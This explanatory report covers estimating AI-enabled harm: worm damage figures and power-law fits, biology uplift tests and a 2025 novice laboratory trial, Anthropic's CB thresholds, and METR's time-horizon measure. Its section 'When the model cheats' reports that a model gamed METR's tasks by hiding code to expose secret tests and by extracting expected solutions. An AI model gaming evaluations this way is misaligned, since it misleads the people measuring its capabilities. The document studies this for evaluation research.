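The experts and forecasters in the table answered a survey that GovAI ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. In mid-2025, 13 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and 8 cybersecurity experts responded. Only 4 experts answered the second round that winter, and the table's expert column comes from them. Halstead and Righetti recruited the experts by convenience, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Everyone read a 16-page briefing that left out the authors' own probabilities,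 but respondents could not discuss their answers with each other. Individual estimates of willingness ranged from near zero to over 60 per cent for every class.

The median expert, the median forecaster, and Halstead and Righetti nevertheless agreed on the size of the risk to within about a factor of ten. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the experts and forecasters never estimated the damage from an attack. Halstead and Righetti supplied that figure, which has the widest range, for all three groups.

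Respondents also estimated the risk directly, without the formula. Under the AI scenario, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median for the year's total damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. This implies they expected at least a couple of billion dollars of damage a year without further progress in AI. By comparison, damage from the two 2017 attacks averages about $0.7 billion a year since 2009.

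The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the imagined test result in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than its predecessors. Halstead and Righetti don't think the survey's condition has been met, because at the time of writing nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they can't rule out that such a version would meet it, and they now consider both dates conservative.

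### Where the damage figures come from

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of NotPetya's cost that explains its method. Crosignani and colleagues added up the $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, then compared those companies' customers and suppliers with similar unaffected firms and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is about $12 billion in 2026 money. This may be too high because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, but it also omits losses to governments and all losses in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections were. Adding a rough allowance for these omissions gives $17 billion.

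A second method starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP. Dividing that loss by the number of infections and adjusting for each affected country's wealth gives a worldwide total of $2.6 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations". The number of infections comes from one anonymous expert, who based it on what he saw while helping large companies recover. Halstead and Righetti settle on a range of $3 billion to $10 billion and put more weight on the upper end.

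The evidence for WannaCry is poorer than for NotPetya. They estimate that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion. The lower limit comes from scaling up a study of English hospitals to the whole world, which gives about $1 billion. The upper limit is WannaCry's 230,000 infections multiplied by NotPetya's cost per infection, about $17,000. But two published estimates of the cost to England's health service, £5.9 million and £92 million, differ by a factor of 15, and a simpler scaling of those gives $4.4 billion to $68 billion worldwide. The estimates for the two incidents are also not independent, because WannaCry's upper limit relies on the figure for NotPetya.

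Damage estimates for older worms vary too widely to be useful here. At a congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ran from $500 million to $30 billion, and a later dataset puts the damage at $65 billion. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the dataset, chose the highest figure where sources disagreed because he wanted to show that, even by the highest estimates, cyber losses were smaller than people feared.

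Neither worm did as much damage as it could have. WannaCry had its kill switch, NotPetya's makers had limited its spread, and Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw before either attack. Halstead and Righetti tried several ways of estimating what worst-case versions would have cost in 2017:

| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours, and no machine has the fix | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
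| Every country loses the same share of GDP as Ukraine | $408 billion |
| Owners replace 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion |
| Scenarios by Lloyd's, the insurance market | $85–193 billion |

The first row assumes that infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours and that damage grows in proportion. Halstead and Righetti reject its upper end, because defenders would disconnect their machines and a company that has already shut down loses little from further infections. The third row seems to contain an error, because the stated inputs, 100 million computers at $500 each, multiply to $50 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case version would have cost around $100 billion in 2017, and take about $150 billion as a rough upper bound for a worm today. This estimate relies mostly on Lloyd's scenarios, which model a worm that spreads by email and have not been tested against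 a real event.

### From two events to a larger one

Insurers and seismologists often describe rare, large events with a power law, in which the probability of a loss of at least x is proportional to x^(−a). The exponent a determines how quickly large events become rare. The attacks of 2017 included one worm that cost about $10 billion in the sixteen years after 2009. If a worm of that size really comes once in sixteen years, the wait for one costing $100 billion would be:

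| Exponent a | An event ten times larger is rarer by | Average wait for a $100 billion worm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 160 years |
| 1.5 | 32 times | about 500 years |
| 2 | 100 times | 1,600 years |

The likelihood of the two attacks' costs under each of these exponents shows which one fits better. Counting only worms that cost at least $1 billion, the likelihood is a² × (x₁x₂)^(−a−1), where a is the exponent and x₁ and x₂ are the costs in billions of dollars. If WannaCry cost $1 billion and NotPetya $10 billion, the likelihood is 0.010 for an exponent of 1 and 0.004 for an exponent of 2, which favours the smaller exponent by only 2.5 to 1. If NotPetya cost $3 billion instead, the larger exponent fits slightly better. If WannaCry cost $4 billion and NotPetya $10 billion, the smaller exponent is favoured by 10 to 1. All three pairs of costs lie within the ranges that Halstead and Righetti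 consider plausible, so which exponent fits better depends on the damage estimates used.

The rate of attacks is also uncertain. Halstead and Righetti calculate a probability of about 13 per cent a year from two attacks in sixteen years. With only two attacks, a standard 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from one every two years to one every 66 years.

A larger sample helps, but the estimates remain very uncertain. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) judged that the past decade's six cyber events with billion-dollar losses were too few to fit any curve. They instead used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 smaller events of all kinds, each of which had hit several organisations. Since the claims didn't show the full economic loss, they used the number of victims as a proxy. The power law they fitted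 has an exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. Extrapolating from it, they estimated that an event causing about $200 billion in losses, 100 times larger than the largest in their data, would occur once in 206 years on average. But when they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the standard deviation was 621 years. Two other curves, on which very large events are rarer, fitted the data slightly better, but not significantly.

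They checked the fitted curve against history, and it matched poorly. It predicts a loss of about $10 billion once in 28 years, but the list of past catastrophes contains nine in the past 28 years. Henderson and colleagues note that most of the losses on that list date from before 2005. Halstead and Righetti think the early damage figures are inflated, which would also explain part of the mismatch.

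Other datasets give similar exponents. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, measured 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per data breach. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports that monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 were mostly of the "infinite mean" type, which means an exponent of 1 or less. In such a distribution, the average loss does not converge as more losses are recorded. With an exponent of 0.74, events ten times larger are 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold step in size contributes 1.8 times as much expected loss as the one below it. The total therefore depends on the largest loss the analyst includes. If worm damage follows this pattern, the $150 billion limit affects Halstead and Righetti's estimate of expected damage more than either incident does.

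### How worms differ from earthquakes

Seismologists can use a power law with more confidence because they have recorded many small earthquakes on faults that change little over centuries, whereas software changes within a few years. Of the 17 major worms in Johansmeyer's dataset, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004, many of them probably the work of single hackers. Microsoft then introduced regular security updates and email filters, largely in response, and the attacks became rare. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 users among WannaCry's victims. The estimated rate therefore depends on which worms an analyst counts and from what year. It is about two every three years for all major worms since 1999, one every eight years for data-destroying worms since 2009, and zero if the count starts in 2018.

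Attackers also choose their methods, and North Korea has less reason to release another worm because it earned almost nothing from WannaCry but stole up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025. A new worm might also differ from the old ones. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* reports that in June 2026 researchers demonstrated a prototype, in an isolated virtual network, that uses AI to adapt as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti had excluded worms of this kind. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), Dan Lahav, who heads the security company Irregular, cautions that laboratory results usually exceed what attackers can achieve outside the lab. Jackson, Raman and colleagues write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the usual frameworks for quantifying cyber risk assume human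 attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable.

Copies of the same program have the same flaw wherever they run, so a single attack can affect many of them. About 400 million computers had the flaw that WannaCry exploited. Insurers can spread flood risk across valleys because a flood in one does not reach the next, but spreading computers across locations does not remove a flaw they share. E. P. Epler warned reactor designers about this kind of common-cause failure on a much smaller scale. Counting small incidents does not reveal the risk.

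Defenders also react, sometimes within hours. As news of NotPetya spread, companies it had not reached switched off their computers by hand. AI should also help defenders find and fix flaws, but Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to benefit first, during the two weeks to three months before most users install a fix. A rate from before attackers or defenders gain such an advantage is a poor guide to the years after it.

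### AI incidents as base rates

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are one possible source for the base rate of harm from AI, meaning how often it has happened so far. Both draw mainly on news reports, so they mostly record incidents that journalists heard about and found interesting. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a break-in, and someone who misuses an open-weight model on their own computer may leave no trace that a developer could find. The number of entries can rise because harm has increased, more people use AI, or newspapers have become more interested in AI.

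The entries also tend to contain too little detail for a risk model. To estimate capability and willingness separately, an analyst would need to know who attacked, how many others tried and failed, and which step stopped them. News reports rarely cover failed attempts. Insurance claims are better documented. Henderson and colleagues used a language model to sort theirs into separate events, and a manual check of 600 found only four errors. But they were matching claims to known events such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. A victim usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI, let alone whether the attack would have succeeded without it. Uplift in that sense can't be measured from a list of incidents.

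Incidents are much better at showing that a path to harm is real. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. By Anthropic's account, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. If that account is accurate, an AI model has run most of at least one espionage campaign against real targets, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted was possible before.

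The report supports little beyond that. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service, and it published few technical details that outsiders could check. A state-sponsored group could probably have broken into some of the targets without AI, so the successful break-ins don't measure uplift. According to Anthropic, the model reported finding passwords that did not work, which suggests that full automation was still some way off.

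Halstead and Righetti ran the second round of their survey partly so that respondents could revise their estimates after reading Anthropic's report. But they also extended the period in the questions from three months to twelve, and half of the experts did not take part again. Comparing the two rounds therefore doesn't show how much the incident changed the experts' views.

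## Biological weapons: written tests and a laboratory trial

Analysts of computer worms could start from two real attacks. There is no public record of anyone building a biological weapon with an AI model's help, so developers estimate this risk from tests that stop well short of an attack. They usually begin with written questions about laboratory work. Getting from a test score to an attack takes several steps, and each one rests on an assumption:

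| Proxy | What must be true for it to indicate the next one |
|---|---|
| A model scores well on written questions | Novices ask it the right things and notice when it is wrong |
| Novices write better plans with its help | They can carry out the plans by hand |
| Novices succeed at harmless laboratory tasks | They could also get materials, equip a laboratory and complete the whole process with a dangerous agent |
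| Someone is able to make a weapon | That person wants to use it, and nobody stops them |

If novices cannot use good advice, a model's score on a written test makes it look more dangerous than it is. A study of novices can also understate the danger, because an attacker may have more time, money or training than the participants.

### Written tests and written plans

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote one of the main tests. Each question describes a virology experiment that has gone wrong, and the model has to work out why. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, gives results for 350 of these questions. Every model in the comparison scored above the human average of 40 per cent. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on questions from their own specialties.

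In a second test, ProtocolQA, the testers insert a serious error into published laboratory instructions, describe the failed result and ask how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions so that the model had to write an answer instead of picking one from a list, and asked 19 scientists with PhDs to answer them for comparison.

Newer tests come closer to real work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents tasks that need both biology and software skills, and the leading models match or exceed experts on it. In the same study, o4-mini, a 2025 model, wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then joined pieces of DNA. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of 100 tasks on raw experimental data. ("Wet lab" means laboratory work with biological samples.) OpenAI criticizes older tests for using charts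 and images chosen for scientific papers, which are tidier than what scientists see in the lab.

Written tests were most useful when models did badly on them. A model that can't answer basic questions about an experiment is unlikely to help anyone perform it, so a low score was good evidence of safety. A high score could mean that the model would help a novice a great deal, or hardly at all. Once models overtook experts on these tests, developers no longer had low scores to show that a model was safe, and adding more questions of the same sort will not provide that evidence.

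Some studies therefore test people using a model. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

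In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection asked the narrower question of whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3 did, an open-weight model that was already available. The trial was small, and the result was not statistically significant. Graders scored the plans against 14 features that specialists thought a workable protocol should have, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

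### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

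The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance. They lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and was consulted on its design, but had no authority over the design.

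| Outcome | With AI | Internet alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, by one person. Its best result was in growing cells, where it also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of AI about 2.5 per cent of the time, which passes the usual 5 per cent standard. But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not correct for having several chances at a positive result. The simplest correction multiplies the 2.5 per cent by four, giving about 10 per cent, which fails the standard.

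The results look better for AI when partial progress is counted. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them. They also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial, three core and two supporting. The model estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times for a typical task (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.3 times for the core sequence. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main comparison because they devised it after seeing the data.

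The ratios were four and five for written work but only about 1.4 in the laboratory. The size of this drop is uncertain because the studies used different people, tasks and models. No known rule would have predicted laboratory success from written success, in the way that the pressure at a given distance can be predicted from a mass of TNT.

### What the trial could have detected

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. About 75 people per group would have given them 90 per cent power to detect that gap. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and so few participants succeeded that the power fell far below that level. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices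 in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account from the non-profit that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

Five of the 76 people who had only the internet succeeded. For the difference to be statistically significant on the test that Hong and colleagues used, at least 13 of the 77 people in the AI group had to succeed. That is 17 per cent, or 2.6 times the internet group's rate. A real effect of that size would often have fallen short of significance by chance. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true success rate with AI had to be about 21 per cent, slightly more than three times the rate without it.

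Hong and colleagues calculated a slightly higher power, at 36 per cent if AI doubled the odds of success and 73 per cent if it tripled them. Tripled odds would mean a success rate of about 17 per cent, and recalculating with their exact test gives a power nearer 60 per cent for that case. Either way, a doubling would probably have gone undetected. Detecting one reliably from such a low starting rate would take around 260 people in each group, and detecting an uplift of 1.4 times would take about 1,300.

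The trial is much better evidence against a large effect. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95 per cent interval for the true success rate with AI runs from about 2 to 13 per cent, which excludes the 40 per cent Hong and colleagues had planned for. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's is less certain, because the internet group's rate is uncertain too. The interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI having more than doubled novices' success rate or cut it by three-quarters. A regulator assessing the worst credible case should use the top of that interval, and "no significant difference" is a misleading summary for that purpose.

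### Hands or bad advice

One explanation for the result is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is consistent with this explanation. If novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, better written advice will not help them much, and the barrier should last through several generations of AI models.

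But the cell-growing task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and more than half of the novices completed it with only the internet. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had worked with both the right pieces and the right method. The original analysis had made the handwork look like the obstacle because it counted 56 people who requested the right pieces, but many of them had also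 requested wrong pieces and then used those. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate of the handwork is 41 per cent when measured against the 29, compared with 21 per cent against the 56.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, which did the reanalysis, acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 may also have been more capable to begin with, in which case 41 per cent is too high an estimate for novices in general. SecureBio isn't a neutral party, because it also wrote the virology test whose practical relevance the trial put in doubt. Still, the notebooks show which pieces people used, and choosing them required no manual skill, so at least part of the failure came from planning, and bad advice from the models contributed to it.

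The distinction matters because 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, and they handle badly written questions better. On this account, the trial's result reflected a temporary weakness in the models, and a repeat with newer models could show more uplift.

Nobody appears to have published such a repeat. As of early November 2026, there is no laboratory result on uplift from a 2026 model, and Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. The 2025 trial mostly used models from the first half of that year. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended. According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. This does not establish uplift, because five people in the American trial succeeded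 without AI.

The trial has other limits besides age. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, ready materials, simplified tasks and models without safety filters, which made success easier than it would be for an attacker. But they had eight weeks and only four hours' training in using AI, and could not study the subject outside the sessions, which made success harder. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the model, although participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

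The trial also measured how the average novice performed and included no experienced biologists or teams, whereas an attack needs only one person or group to succeed. A model that is useless to most beginners could still help a biology graduate who knows which of its answers to distrust.

### From the laboratory to an attack

Halstead and Righetti estimated the risk from worms by multiplying attackers' capability by their willingness. For biology, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked people to estimate the overall risk directly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists first predicted the trial's result. They then gave the probability that in 2028 humans would cause a disease outbreak, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or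 $1 trillion in damage.

This tested the forecasters before anyone relied on their risk estimates, and most did poorly. Their median predictions for the core sequence were 12 per cent with the internet and 27 per cent with AI. The virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, and the superforecasters the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain, but when the researchers resampled the answers, the order stayed the same more than three-quarters of the time. Most respondents expected AI to help more than it did, perhaps because they gave too much weight to models' scores on written tests.

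The median estimate of the probability of an outbreak was 0.3 per cent before the results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Before the results, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. The range narrowed after respondents saw the results and one another's forecasts, which may be because they learned something or because people tend to move towards a group's view.

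Parry and colleagues also asked what respondents would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models came out differently:

| Success rate with AI in a future trial | Median probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The three answers lie close to a straight line. Each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 of a percentage point to the outbreak risk, and at zero success the line gives a risk of about 0.2 per cent. Respondents seem to have thought that most of the present risk comes from laboratory accidents and people who already have the skills, not from AI-assisted novices. The top of the trial's interval, 2.6 times the internet group's rate, corresponds to about 17 per cent success. On the same line, that gives an outbreak risk of a little over 0.5 per cent, which is not quite double the forecasters' estimate.

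This is the only place where these studies convert a laboratory result into an attack probability, and the conversion has no independent support. Waiting a year would not show whether a forecast of 0.3 per cent for that year was right. The respondents had also just misjudged an easier question about the same tasks. Their median forecast for success with AI is 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 per cent in 2030. If the argument about bad advice is right, those figures are too low, and a repeat of the trial would show this within months.

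### How Anthropic decides

Developers have to decide on safeguards without such a conversion. In 2026 Anthropic used two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its policy, defines the first, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy existing weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

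Anthropic has acted on the first kind of risk when it couldn't rule it out. In May 2025, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out serious uplift after written tests, planning trials and expert probing, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. In 2026 it went further and judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time. That July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

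The laboratory trial is the closest thing to a direct test of CB-1. Four-fifths of its participants were undergraduates, and most studied science or a related subject. It found no significant effect, but Anthropic treats its newer models as having reached the CB-1 threshold. These positions are compatible because the models are a year apart and the trial could easily have missed a doubling. Treating an unproven capability as real also does less harm than dismissing a real one, as long as the safeguards don't obstruct too much legitimate research. But the CB-1 decision then rests on the earlier proxies in the chain, which overstated novices' success in 2025.

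Anthropic reached the opposite decision on CB-2, where a mistake would be more serious. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold previously described a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although replacing a specialist sounds like a stricter requirement than assisting a team. In June 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said that the judgement was less clear than for earlier models and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording, that last finding would have been harder to reconcile with the conclusion that the model was below CB-2.

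Much of this depends on expert judgement. *Section 2*, from the same set of notes as *CB Threat Models*, reports that Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many of Anthropic's concrete tests, so concluding that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgement calls. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise make such weapons, and said that this assessment was uncertain.

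One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check how useful the written tests are. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create SecureBio's virology test and $2.9 million for another biology test. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so running one for every release is impractical. The author accepts that the plan suits only releases that a developer can reverse, for example by tightening safeguards on a model it hosts. Nobody can recall an open-weight model if a trial six months later finds that it helps novices make viruses. Trials for CB-2 would be even harder, because expert teams are hard to recruit and success at making something new is hard to define in advance.

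## Human working time as a measure of AI capability

Each of the biology tests covered a narrow skill, and a score of 60% on one is not comparable to 60% on another. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed a common unit, the time that skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long a model can work without help. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

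### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 2 hours and 8 hours average to 4 hours, not 5. If it has no reliable human time for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

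probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. This is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of task length, so that every doubling is an equal step. The length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time follows from the same formula:

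80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In late 2025 METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on its original suite of 170 tasks. As the news site The Decoder reported, the 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58. At that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, so to get from even odds to four to one, the task has to be almost eleven times shorter. A steeper curve through the same 50% point would describe a much more dependable model:

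| Human time for the task | Success with β = 0.58 | Success with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 97% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 83% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 23% |

The top rows matter most to anyone for whom a failure would be serious, such as a hospital that lets a model alter its software, or an intruder whose first mistake would alert the defenders. If a job consists of ten 27-minute tasks that must all succeed, and failures are independent, Opus 4.5 would complete it about 11 per cent of the time. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR in January 2026, notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. The curve can't show how long a task a model could complete that reliably. Extending it to 99 per cent gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, but that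 figure mostly reflects the shape of the formula. He estimates that actually measuring the 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, every model's measured 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

An attacker who can fail without consequences can keep retrying, but this helps less than the one-in-three success rate in the bottom row suggests. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at every task had an even chance of success, five attempts would solve 97 per cent of the tasks. Because GPT-5 always failed at about a third of them, more attempts would probably not solve much more than two-thirds.

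The 50% and 80% horizons also depend on each other, because both come from one fitted curve. In March 2026, a METR analyst took Claude Opus 4.6's results, which included failures on a few very easy tasks, and changed them to a perfect record on everything under 15 minutes. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve became steeper. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical model was strictly better.

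Most of the corrections that METR tried in that analysis would raise the 80% horizons of recent models. But an outside reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that these horizons are already about ten times too high, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

### Running out of long tasks

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person 8 hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours. By February, METR was calling the new suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of it.

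To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest ones. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public would lower the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR thinks the difference is more likely because a handful of them happened to suit the model.

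The task lengths are uncertain too. METR found that 80 per cent of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of the estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are therefore probably too high, since overestimated tasks are more likely to appear among the longest. Correcting for this might shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though METR is very unsure of the size of the correction. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

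### When the model cheats

A month later METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a different problem. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests for its final answer. In another it extracted source code containing the expected solution. METR (2026) got very different horizons depending on how it counted these attempts:

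| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval is nearly six years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it never did, although finding a hidden test suite is a skill that an attacker might value. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The horizon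 therefore depends on METR's prompts and the model's habits as well as the model's ability.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks extend the range of what METR measures, but their scores depend on somebody's opinion instead of an automatic pass mark.

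### Hours compared with kilograms of TNT

An equivalence is sound when both things act through the same quantity, as TNT and a distant gas explosion both act through pressure. The time a task takes a human and its difficulty for an AI model have no such common cause. METR's March analysis calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for that difficulty. A model's time horizon can vary widely between kinds of work. METR's January note gives horizons for visual computer use that are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes. OpenAI found that the prices of a set of freelance programming jobs, which ought to track the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success, and METR's author says he still doesn't know why.

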